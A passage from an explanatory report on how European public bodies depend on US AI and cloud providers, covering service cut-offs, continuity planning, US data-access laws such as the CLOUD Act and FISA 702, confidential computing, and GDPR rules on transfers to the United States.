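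European security agencies had already experienced this with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic itself had restricted to selected organisations from April because of its hacking ability. The model had found vulnerabilities in financial software used by banks across the eurozone, according to The Next Web, and the European Central Bank called the banks together to discuss the consequences. Agencies without access could not see the findings, so they could not check their own systems. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (2026).

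On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, though the two sides still had to agree on secure access. Eleven days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5. The White House had also opposed Anthropic's earlier plan to give Mythos to 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity. A foreign agency may therefore need the consent of both the provider and the provider's government.

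### The prosecutor's email account

A 2025 dispute shows how easily people exaggerate a cut-off. The International Criminal Court in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against its officials, chiefly because the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, was the first target. US companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions.

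In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many commentators concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official.

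Both reports can be true, since one official can lose an account while the institution keeps its service. It is not publicly clear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disabled the official's account. The claim that the whole court lost service still circulates. In a House of Commons debate on 10 March 2026, an MP gave the court as an example of a body whose Microsoft systems had been withdrawn (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

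The risk remains despite Microsoft's denial. The sanctions applied to one person, and he lost his email. If the US government sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft would have to stop serving it or get a licence to continue. An office that uses an assistant inside its office suite would also lose its emails and files, because they are in the same account. The court evidently took the risk seriously, as it later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source suite.

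### The Cabinet Office's eleven tools

In November 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, answered a freedom-of-information request about its AI tools. Ten of the eleven tools use models from US companies. The department withheld its plans for continuing work if it lost access to those models.

The number alone is a poor measure of the danger. A US company's open-weight model on a British server would count among the ten, but the US government could not switch it off. Losing a chatbot that staff use to improve their emails would also matter much less than losing a system that sorts applications. The disclosure would have been more useful if the department had stated who hosts each model and how long it could manage without each tool.

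Departments have good reason to keep the details of such plans secret, because the details would show an attacker where a department is weakest. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether a plan is any good or whether staff have tried it. The Cabinet Office could publish the date of its last exercise and the number of tools with a tested replacement without helping an attacker much.

In June, before the cut-off, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. In July the committee warned that Britain could find its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says government orders can now withdraw US models, but describes sovereign control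 of AI as a complex problem.

### Policy made by contract

Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank that favours strong regulation, see a deeper problem in the Pentagon dispute, which is that an AI system's settings and terms of use increasingly determine what a government does as the system's role grows. Governments usually buy AI for the general purpose of providing "intelligence", which makes it easy to hand over more and more decisions. Research also shows that people tend to trust a machine's recommendation even when they know it may be wrong.

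Officials and companies negotiate those terms in contracts. A federal regulation normally requires a published draft and a public comment period, and career civil servants do much of the work. Procurement lacks many of these steps, and political appointees can dominate it more easily. Goodwin and Salem point out that in this case a company's resolve kept the Defense Department from using Claude in autonomous weapons, when a law should have settled the question.

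Governments have long bought from private firms, including weapons, prisons and payroll software. Legislatures control the budget and write procurement law, and ministers answer for what they sign. Suppliers have also refused certain uses before. Years ago, European drug makers stopped selling certain drugs for executions in the United States, and several states had to change their methods. The Anthropic dispute was also public, and it received far more attention than most draft regulations do.

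Goodwin and Salem partly anticipate this reply. They write that a person still has to decide whether to use a tank, and that even the private security company Blackwater worked in Iraq within relatively defined limits. An AI system, by contrast, can take over part of the decision. This argument is convincing for a system that proposes targets or ranks applications for benefits. It is much weaker for one that shortens letters, because the official still makes the decision and can read the original.

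GSA's new contract clause partly fits their argument, because it took effect before the full public rulemaking. But GSA published a draft first and changed it after criticism, so contract terms can get some public scrutiny if the buyer wants it.

Goodwin and Salem's main proposal is modest. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or make the Pentagon certify that it doesn't use AI in these ways. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act similarly restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies, and agencies then wrote the detailed rules. If such a law had existed in 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had much less to argue about. Goodwin and Salem also want civil servants to build the government's AI tools in the long run, which would be far more expensive.

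### What a usable continuity plan contains

A plan has to deal with each cause separately, because a backup that works for one can fail for another.

| Cause | Recent case | Warning | Backup that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider refuses a use | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Weeks or months of negotiation | A provider whose terms allow the use |
| Own government bans the provider | Claude in US agencies | Days, then up to six months to finish | Any other approved provider |
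| Foreign government restricts the provider | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours at most | A provider outside that country's reach, or a model on the agency's own servers |
| Service fails or provider withdraws it | ChatGPT outage; model retirements | None for a fault, often 60 days for a retirement | Another model, or the same one from a different host |

The third row is the hardest case for a European office. An office that uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT in reserve is well protected against a ban on Anthropic or a fault at one company, but a single US order could affect both services.

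The plan starts with a list of every tool, the model behind it, the company that hosts the model, and the countries whose governments can give orders to those companies. The list has to include models inside products the office bought for other reasons. An office that looked only at its own contracts in February would have missed Claude inside Copilot.

For each tool, the office records how long it can manage without it. Suppose the tax office from the earlier example receives 2,000 letters a day, and a clerk needs three minutes longer to read a letter than to read its summary. Losing the summaries would add 100 hours of work a day, enough for about 13 full-time clerks. The office could cover that for a week with overtime. If it had cut 13 posts because of the summaries, it could no longer rely on people reading the letters. A hotline assistant that answers citizens at night may need a replacement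 within an hour.

For the urgent tools, the office needs a second model that it can use immediately. The contract, security approval and staff accounts need to be in place beforehand, because each can take months. The office also keeps its prompts, source documents and test cases outside the provider's systems and runs the tests on the backup model every few months to find problems before an emergency.

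*AI assistant*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, describes a useful design in which a platform could switch between Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and models that the department hosts itself. So far this is a hypothesis the department wants to test. If the department ran the whole platform, including its own models, in one US company's cloud, an order against that company could shut it all down at once.

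Contracts help less here than in an ordinary change of provider. No company can promise to disobey its own government, and Anthropic shut down its models within hours although it thought the order was mistaken. A contract can still require the provider to notify the office at once, refund the fees and let the office export its data while the service is suspended.

The plan should also name someone with the authority to switch tools at 11:21 on a Friday night, and a deputy. The office should keep a paper copy, because a plan stored in a Microsoft account can't be opened if that account fails. The office can then test the plan by turning off the main tool for a day without warning staff. It will probably learn more from the complaints than from the plan itself, especially about tools missing from the list.

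## Can US authorities reach data held in a European data centre?

The US government can order an American company to hand over a customer's data, just as it ordered one to switch off Fable 5. The two main laws are the CLOUD Act of 2018, which criminal investigators use, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA 702), which intelligence agencies use to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Both can reach data on a server in Dublin or Frankfurt, because the order goes to the company that can retrieve the data.

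Critics often cite the two laws in one breath, but they work very differently.

| | CLOUD Act | FISA 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal, state and local criminal investigators | Intelligence agencies |
| Whose data | Anyone's | Those of non-Americans believed to be outside the US |
| For what | Evidence of a crime that US courts can try | Foreign intelligence |
| Standard of proof | Probable cause for the text itself, less for account records | No probable cause for individual targets |
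| Court control | A judge signs each warrant | A secret court approves the general rules for up to a year |
| Does the customer find out? | The provider may say so unless a court forbids it | No |
| What the provider can do | Ask the court to narrow or cancel the warrant | Challenge the order before the secret court |

### Warrants in criminal cases

In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Act applies to companies that carry messages or that store or process data for the public, so it almost certainly applies to chatbot services.

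US investigators need a warrant to get the text of prompts and answers. To obtain one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the data contain evidence of a particular crime. Corine de Bilbao, Microsoft's president in France, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the crime must be serious, such as terrorism or child abuse, according to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). US law sets no such threshold for these warrants.

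Suppose US prosecutors believe that the taxpayer in the earlier example sold fake shares to Americans, and that her letter to the tax office describes her finances. They could seek a warrant for the chatbot provider's copy of the letter, but they would have to know that a clerk had pasted it into a chatbot and act before the provider deleted it. They would more naturally ask the tax office's government for the file under a legal-assistance treaty.

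A provider can challenge a warrant because it is too broad or conflicts with another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives it a statutory right to raise such a conflict only if the other country has a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise it has to rely on comity, the practice by which courts weigh other countries' interests against their own. Microsoft promises in its contracts to contest every request in court. A challenge can narrow or delay a warrant, but a judge decides whether the provider must comply.

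### Surveillance for foreign intelligence

Under FISA 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules on whom intelligence agencies may target and how they handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules. Once it approves them, the agencies pick the targets themselves and direct providers to help. The court makes no finding of probable cause about any individual target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*.

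US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the privacy group anoni.net. That is about one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. In a fact sheet, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats describe the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. The legal definition is wider, because foreign intelligence includes information that relates to US foreign affairs. A trade negotiator could therefore be a target without having done anything wrong, though a clerk who grants tax extensions would be an unlikely one.

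In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that have to help. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, called it "a dizzying range" in testimony. The change matters little for chatbots, because companies that store or process data for the public already had to help. It matters more for firms that only run a data centre or maintain its equipment.

Section 702, unlike the CLOUD Act, does not mention servers abroad. Richard (2025) nevertheless interprets it as covering them in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, and European critics generally do too. The report also lists Executive Order 12333, under which US agencies collect intelligence abroad by their own technical means, including in bulk. This collection does not depend on a provider's cooperation, so choosing a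 European provider does not rule it out.

### FISA 702 has expired, but collection continues

Congress let FISA 702 expire on 12 June 2026, after two short extensions in April. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new set of rules in March, and orders already in force stay valid until they run out, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. Until then, providers must keep handing over data, and the court can hold a company that refuses in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A provider could argue that its duty ended with the law, but the court rejected a similar argument in 2008, after a predecessor of FISA 702 had expired. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expect such challenges to fail.

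In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to do so before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insist on reforms first (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The main reform would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. It would not help European officials, because it protects only Americans.

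If Congress does not act, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would greatly reduce the number of people under surveillance. But public bodies would gain less than private citizens. FISA counts a foreign government and any part of it as a foreign power, so a European ministry automatically meets that part of the test.

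### Who has control?

A company has possession or custody of data on its own servers. US courts disagree about what counts as control. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain them in practice.

An office in Germany might use ChatGPT Enterprise under a contract with OpenAI Ireland, which belongs to an American group. According to a document published by France's Assemblée nationale, the CLOUD Act applies to any company incorporated in the United States and to the companies it controls. A parent can normally instruct a subsidiary that it owns outright, and the parent's engineers often run the subsidiary's systems, so the parent probably has control under both versions of the test, even when the contract is with the European subsidiary.

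Amazon has tried to avoid meeting the practical part of the test. In January 2026 it opened a European cloud that is physically separate from its other data centres and operated only by European staff. If its US staff cannot log in, Amazon can argue that it has no practical ability to fetch a customer's data. But Amazon still owns the European company, and a court that looks at legal rights could order it to use its rights as owner to get the data. The European managers would then have to choose between following Amazon's instructions and obeying EU law, which restricts such handovers.

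A European company that runs American software is better placed to keep data from US authorities. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini founded, offers Microsoft's cloud services from data centres with no connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft says it holds no shares in Bleu and has no operational control. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, does the same with Google's technology. Google has a non-voting observer's seat at S3NS. A warrant served on Microsoft or Google for a customer's text on these systems should fail because neither company has the data or a way to get them.

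The software itself remains a risk. Microsoft and Google write the updates, so the operator has to check that a new version does not send data out. The US government could also stop the supply of updates. A government office that wants an AI assistant in its word processor has a more immediate problem, because the French security certification that S3NS received in December 2025 does not cover office suites or other finished applications.

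US authorities cannot serve an order on a European provider with no presence in the United States. They have to ask its government for help, and a European judge or prosecutor decides under local law. But most sizeable providers have some American link. For example, Deutsche Telekom, which owns T-Systems, holds a large stake in T-Mobile US. An American subsidiary has no control over its parent's data in Germany, but a US court could give the parent orders directly if the parent does enough business in the United States. According to Richard's report, the CLOUD Act even covers non-American firms that merely have American customers, but a US court would look at how substantial those ties are.

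The nationality of a model's developer does little to determine whether US authorities can reach the data. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to models from the French company Mistral. An office that uses a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud sends its text to Microsoft, so US authorities would serve a warrant for that text on Microsoft.

### How often it happens

The most direct statements on how often this happens come from the French hearing in May 2026, because representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, testified there under oath.

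| Company | Statement about disclosures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None of data from European public administrations, one involving a private company in three years | Where that company was and which law applied |
| AWS | None to the US government of data belonging to companies or governments outside the US | How many requests it received and resisted |
| Google | FISA figures only as a range, from 0 to 500 | Whether the number is zero, and whose data were involved |

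For criminal warrants, these figures are fairly good evidence. The cases often end in open court, customers often learn of the warrants eventually, and a company caught lying about the figures would lose government contracts across Europe. The figures are also plausible, since prosecutors rarely need a foreign ministry's files to solve a crime.

They are much weaker evidence about FISA 702. US law lets companies publish the number of FISA requests only in broad bands and after a delay, and a company that had handed over a European ministry's prompts could not lawfully say so. Arnaud David of AWS said that AWS's count included secret requests. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked how a company could report an exact number of requests that it must keep secret, and why Congress was fighting over a law that apparently produced nothing. Google's representative said that its French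 staff knew no more than the published range, so the managers who testify in Paris may not know what requests their companies have received.

None of the three spoke for OpenAI or Anthropic, which also hold officials' text. Google's figures show that it receives nearly 15,000 data requests from French authorities in a typical year and answers about 80% of them. Police everywhere ask cloud companies for data, and an EU regulation on electronic evidence now lets a member state's authorities order a provider to produce data regardless of where it stores them. Because Europe has adopted much the same technique, its objection to the CLOUD Act is mostly about whose courts are in charge.

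### What Microsoft's lawyer told the Senate

Testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 is often cited in European debates on this subject. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) records that an inquiry into public procurement summoned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, for 10 June. The trade site PPC Land reports that senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement, and that he could not. He added that Microsoft was bound by contract to resist such requests, and that none had affected a European company. ActuIA, a French AI news site, quotes Microsoft's side as saying "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

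Carniaux described a legal duty that was already clear to American lawyers in 2018 and reported no case of Microsoft passing on European data. Campaigners nevertheless cite the testimony as an admission that it does. The testimony matters because a company that advertises data protection conceded under oath that it cannot keep its promises when it receives a valid order.

Microsoft has since been less direct. At the 2026 hearing Latombe recalled that the company's head had called the exchange a stupid answer to a stupid question, and that Carniaux had lost his job days after testifying. De Bilbao said Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with the hearing. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, then asked the companies whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld a request. De Bilbao repeated that Microsoft contests requests and offered a written answer.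 David called the case hypothetical. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company obeys judges, be they German, Canadian, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain sensibly took the other replies as a yes.

### Why encryption protects files better than chats

If a tax office encrypts its archive and keeps the only key on a device in its own building, a cloud company served with a warrant can hand over only scrambled data. According to Richard's report, ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that most customers store their keys in the cloud too. The agency does not consider encryption sufficient protection against foreign laws.

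Holding its own encryption key does not protect the data an office processes with a chatbot. When a clerk asks for a summary of an archived letter, the office's system has to release the key or the decrypted letter, because the model works on the unencrypted text. For a few seconds, the letter is readable in the memory of a server that the provider runs, and the provider could copy it, by choice or under an order. The office can later withdraw the key to make the archive unreadable again, but that doesn't affect any copy already made. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models.

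Zero data retention helps against a criminal warrant for the same reason it helps against a preservation order like the one in the New York Times case. It helps less against FISA 702, because an agency can direct a provider to help collect new messages from a target's account as they arrive.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect text while it is being processed. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and encrypts its contents with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud company's administrators and their server management software can access only encrypted data. Recent graphics chips for AI also support this, so a whole language model can run inside an enclave.

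The office also needs to know that it is connected to a real enclave. Before the clerk's software sends the letter, it requests a proof called an attestation. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program loaded in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The clerk's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the office has approved. If both checks pass, the software encrypts the letter so that only this enclave can open it. The model writes its summary inside the enclave, which encrypts the summary before sending it back.

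Confidential computing with customer-held keys backs the provider's promise not to look at the data with a technical obstacle. This could also matter in court, since a provider that cannot read the text has a good argument that it does not control it. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply data protected this way. AWS says that Nitro, a security system built into its servers, similarly keeps its own operators out.

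But an attestation shows only which program is running. If the provider's program saves a copy of each prompt, the letter will leak even though the fingerprint matches. Someone independent has to read the code, and read it again after every update. Text also leaves the enclave when the assistant searches the web or passes a suspicious prompt to a human reviewer.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach cheap equipment to its memory and extract secret keys, including the ones that sign attestations. Chip makers generally say their protection does not cover such attacks. This is acceptable for most threats, because an outsider would have to break into a guarded data centre, but here the cloud company that would receive the order owns the data centre. Such an attack would still take far more effort than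 copying a log, and it isn't clear that a US court could force a company to carry one out. The office also has to trust the chip makers, and the main ones, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American.

### Small risk or loss of control

People draw different conclusions from these facts. Some focus on how likely US authorities are to read a given office's text. For the letter about a tax extension, the probability is tiny, because US authorities have no interest in it, a judge must approve a criminal warrant, and Microsoft and AWS report no public-sector disclosures. Moving to another host also carries risks. Julien Lépine of AWS told the inquiry that the 80% of computing that organisations still run on traditional systems is often less secure than the cloud. AWS has a commercial interest in that claim, but it holds for a small town with one IT employee, where a criminal hacker is far more likely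 than the NSA to read the data.

The other camp objects to the arrangement itself, because it lets a foreign state obtain the files lawfully and in secret. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026) records that Cigref, the association of large French companies that use IT, made this case to the same inquiry in April 2026. If the office never learns of an access, it cannot warn the people affected, go to court, or notice that it misjudged the risk. A lack of past problems is also little guarantee for the future. Chatelain pointed out that the United States has used laws made for fighting terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. Breaching US sanctions is a crime in the United States, so an official who helps the court could in theory face an ordinary warrant.

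A French Senate inquiry applied this second view to France's national platform for health data, which the state had placed on Microsoft's cloud. Its report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, called the choice a clear error, if not a political failing, because of Microsoft's exposure to US law. The report cited no case in which US authorities had obtained the data. Someone who judges the risk by its probability would reject the argument for that reason, but the inquiry considered the exposure sufficient.

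There is less disagreement about particular kinds of data. ANSSI says that foreign powers are not equally interested in everything public bodies hold. In December 2025 the Senate's law committee used this argument to narrow a bill that would have required all public data to be hosted beyond the reach of foreign law. The committee's version covers only sensitive data, exempts municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and would apply from 2030. Under that rule, a small town could keep using an American chatbot to summarise letters, while a large city would need another host for its sensitive data.

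## When may a European public body send personal data to a foreign AI service?

EU law allows public bodies to use foreign AI services under certain conditions. Most of these conditions also apply to providers based in the EU, and the rules on sending data abroad are considered last. National, regional and local bodies follow the GDPR. The EU's own institutions follow Regulation 2018/1725, which contains nearly the same rules, and answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Police and prosecutors working on criminal cases follow a separate directive and can't rely on the EU–US framework described below.

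### Conditions for any provider

The tax office needs a legal basis for putting the taxpayer's letter into a chatbot. Tax law gives it the task of deciding on requests for more time to pay, and the GDPR lets a public authority process the personal data that such a task requires. The office usually doesn't need a new law for each tool. To process the information about the taxpayer's cancer, it must also meet an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the people concerned. If its hardship rules require it to consider illness, the office can probably rely on such an exception.

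The processing also has to be necessary for the task. In a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreigners, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a register could meet this test without being indispensable if it let officials apply the law more effectively. Summarising 2,000 letters a day, which saves the invented tax office 100 hours of work, could meet that standard. Pasting in a single 300-word letter that the clerk could read in two minutes probably would not. The office may also send only the data the task requires. A summary doesn't require the taxpayer's name, address or tax number, so the office's software could remove them first.

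The office may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees", and much of the dispute is about that phrase. The contract must name the types of data and the purposes, and the processor may depart from the office's documented instructions only if EU or member state law requires it. OpenAI's addendum allows a wider exception, for any law that binds OpenAI. The EDPB said in October 2024 that such wording does not in itself breach the GDPR, but does not release the processor from its duties. The addendum also assumes that customers send no sensitive data, which is a more practical problem for an office whose letters regularly mention illness.

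The provider may use the letter only to provide the service. Training a general model would be a separate purpose, and business contracts exclude it by default. Abuse monitoring is harder to classify. If the provider decides for itself to keep a flagged letter and have its staff read it to protect other customers, the provider is arguably acting as a controller, and the office would need a legal basis for giving it the letter.

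If processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, an office must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts. In the assessment, the office describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary, and lists the risks and the measures against them. A system that processes thousands of letters about debt and illness would almost certainly need an assessment. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the office must consult its supervisory authority before starting.

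The EDPS's current guidance for EU institutions, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), follows much the same order. The EDPS sees "no obstacle in principle" to generative AI in public services if the institution's own rules allow it and it meets all legal requirements. It advises institutions to define the purpose and legal basis, document who is responsible for what, assess the risks and set up procedures for people who want to see, correct or erase their data. It also advises them to determine case by case who is the controller and who is the processor, because the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to those roles.

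Under the guidance, an institution that uses a model someone else developed should check that the model complies with data-protection law and request all the documentation it needs to do so. This is the hardest advice to follow, because most providers publish so little about training data that few institutions will get enough to verify much. The guidance prescribes no particular technical measures and leaves some questions open. National bodies can use it as a checklist, but it does not bind them or their supervisors.

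### Why a ban on personal data is not enough

Many offices try to avoid these conditions by telling staff not to enter personal data. Denmark's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, has found that this often fails. It has received many breach reports about employees who broke internal rules by pasting citizens' data into publicly available AI tools or uploading documents containing it. Some used forbidden tools, while others used approved ones in ways the rules didn't allow. The number of reports from public employees has been rising, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026), which cites figures obtained by the broadcaster TV 2. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since the figures include only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

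In June 2026, after press coverage, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened a case against the municipality of Kerteminde. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) reports that Kerteminde had limited general access on its computers to one AI tool, assessed the tool's risks, and barred staff from using it for actual casework or personal data. The municipality had also considered that staff might ignore the rules. Datatilsynet closed the case without further action but reminded Kerteminde to take suitable measures, including technical ones where necessary, because instructions and bans alone are generally not enough.

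The authority now expects organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers wherever possible and to check that they work, for example by logging AI use and inspecting samples. A filter could block any prompt that contains a Danish civil registration number, but it would let through a letter that names no one but describes a rare illness and a small employer. An office may do better to give staff a tool whose contract and settings allow personal data, since they would have less reason to break the rule.

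### The route to the United States

Once an office has met the general conditions, it must check whether the letter leaves the European Economic Area. A transfer can take place even if the server is in Frankfurt, because the rules also cover remote access by the staff of a company outside the Area. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough.

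The Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Both cases grew out of complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer. In the 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, the court found that US surveillance, including under FISA 702, went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy. The Privacy Shield's ombudsperson was a State Department official who could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

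President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that told US intelligence agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and created a complaint process. A European who suspects surveillance complains through a national data-protection authority. An official in the US intelligence administration examines the case, and the complainant can then ask the new Data Protection Review Court to review the result. The court can order agencies to delete data, but the complainant is told only that the review is complete, not whether any surveillance took place.

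On this basis, the Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. It covers only US companies that certify to the Commerce Department that they follow the framework's privacy principles, more than 3,700 of them in November 2026. An office therefore has to check that the exact company receiving its data is certified, and also check who else that company passes the data to. The framework doesn't cover OpenAI's support contractor in the Philippines, for example, so that transfer needs another basis.

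The framework has survived one court challenge, brought by the French MP Philippe Latombe, who asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court rejected all of his claims on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges secured their independence, and that it didn't matter that the executive had created the court without a statute. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it also held that agencies need no prior approval to collect data in bulk if a court can review the collection afterwards. On automated decisions and security, the court required US protection to be substantially equivalent to Europe's, though not identical, according to another law firm, Clifford Chance (2025).

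*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. Latombe disputes the review court's independence and objects that it was created without a statute, that bulk collection needs no prior approval, and that the US president can secretly extend the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The last point is the most awkward for the Commission, because nobody outside the US government could know whether the published list is complete.

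The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, and it may never consider these arguments. In a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, law professor Theodore Christakis said he expected the court to declare the case inadmissible, because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of other users. Another participant thought the court would be eager to rule on the substance. If Christakis is right, the framework would stay in force without the EU's highest court having examined it.

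### Dismissals at the US watchdogs

The General Court judged the framework as it stood in July 2023. Since then, President Trump has taken control of two bodies whose independence the Commission had relied on.

The first is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes. Under Biden's order, it also checks whether intelligence agencies follow the new limits. In January 2025 the White House removed its Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the board to act. Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling during the appeal. The case was still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board. The dismissals deprived Europeans of the outside body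 best placed to tell them whether the agencies keep to the limits on surveillance, though they did not change those limits or close the review court.

The second is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the privacy promises of certified companies. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss its commissioners without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision expressly mentions their protection from dismissal. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw it (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). The group adds that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the US Justice Department and that its independence depends on an executive order that Trump can change at any time.

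Talus (2026), writing as chair of the EDPB in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework. Talus did not say that it does.

*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that EU and US officials defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC still has the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. Complaints go first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and to arbitration, so few should reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not US government access, and that the assessment was continuing.

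Greenstein makes a good argument about practice, but the Court of Justice has been strict about independence. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could supervise some of their data-protection authorities, and held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to undermine their independence. The standard for a foreign country is somewhat looser, but an argument that nothing has changed in practice would probably still not persuade the court.

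Klingvall's distinction matters more for offices, because the two sides of the framework would fail in different ways. Schrems has said he is preparing a new challenge, but he had not filed it by mid-November. If it reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, the judges can consider developments since 2023, just as they considered later developments in the first Schrems case. They could then examine the FTC and the oversight board, which Latombe's appeal does not address.

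### What an office could fall back on

When the Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield in 2020, it gave its users no grace period. If the Court annulled the present framework in the same way, a public body relying on it would have to find another legal basis immediately or stop sending data.

Most offices would use standard contractual clauses, terms approved by the Commission in which the recipient promises European-level protection. Large providers generally include them in their contracts. The clauses don't bind the US government, so Schrems II requires the exporter to check whether US law lets the recipient keep its promises and, if not, to add protection or stop the transfer.

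The result would depend on why the court had annulled the framework. If it objected to the FTC's loss of independence, an office could probably continue under the clauses, because European authorities and courts enforce them, and the 2022 limits on surveillance protect data sent by any route. If it found that the review court offers no real remedy, the clauses would have the same defect. Encryption would not help much. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB could find no effective technical protection where a cloud company has to process readable data and foreign authorities have excessive powers. The assessment would be easier if Congress let FISA 702 stay expired after the last orders run out in March 2027, although other forms of US collection abroad would continue.

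The GDPR also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognises. This exception suits a tax authority that needs to send one file to its American counterpart in an investigation, but it would not support sending 2,000 letters a day to a foreign AI service.

Removing names before sending the text could help in some cases. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify the people it describes. But other details in a letter can still identify its writer, and software that reliably finds such details is much harder to build than a filter for tax numbers.

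### Keeping the text in Europe

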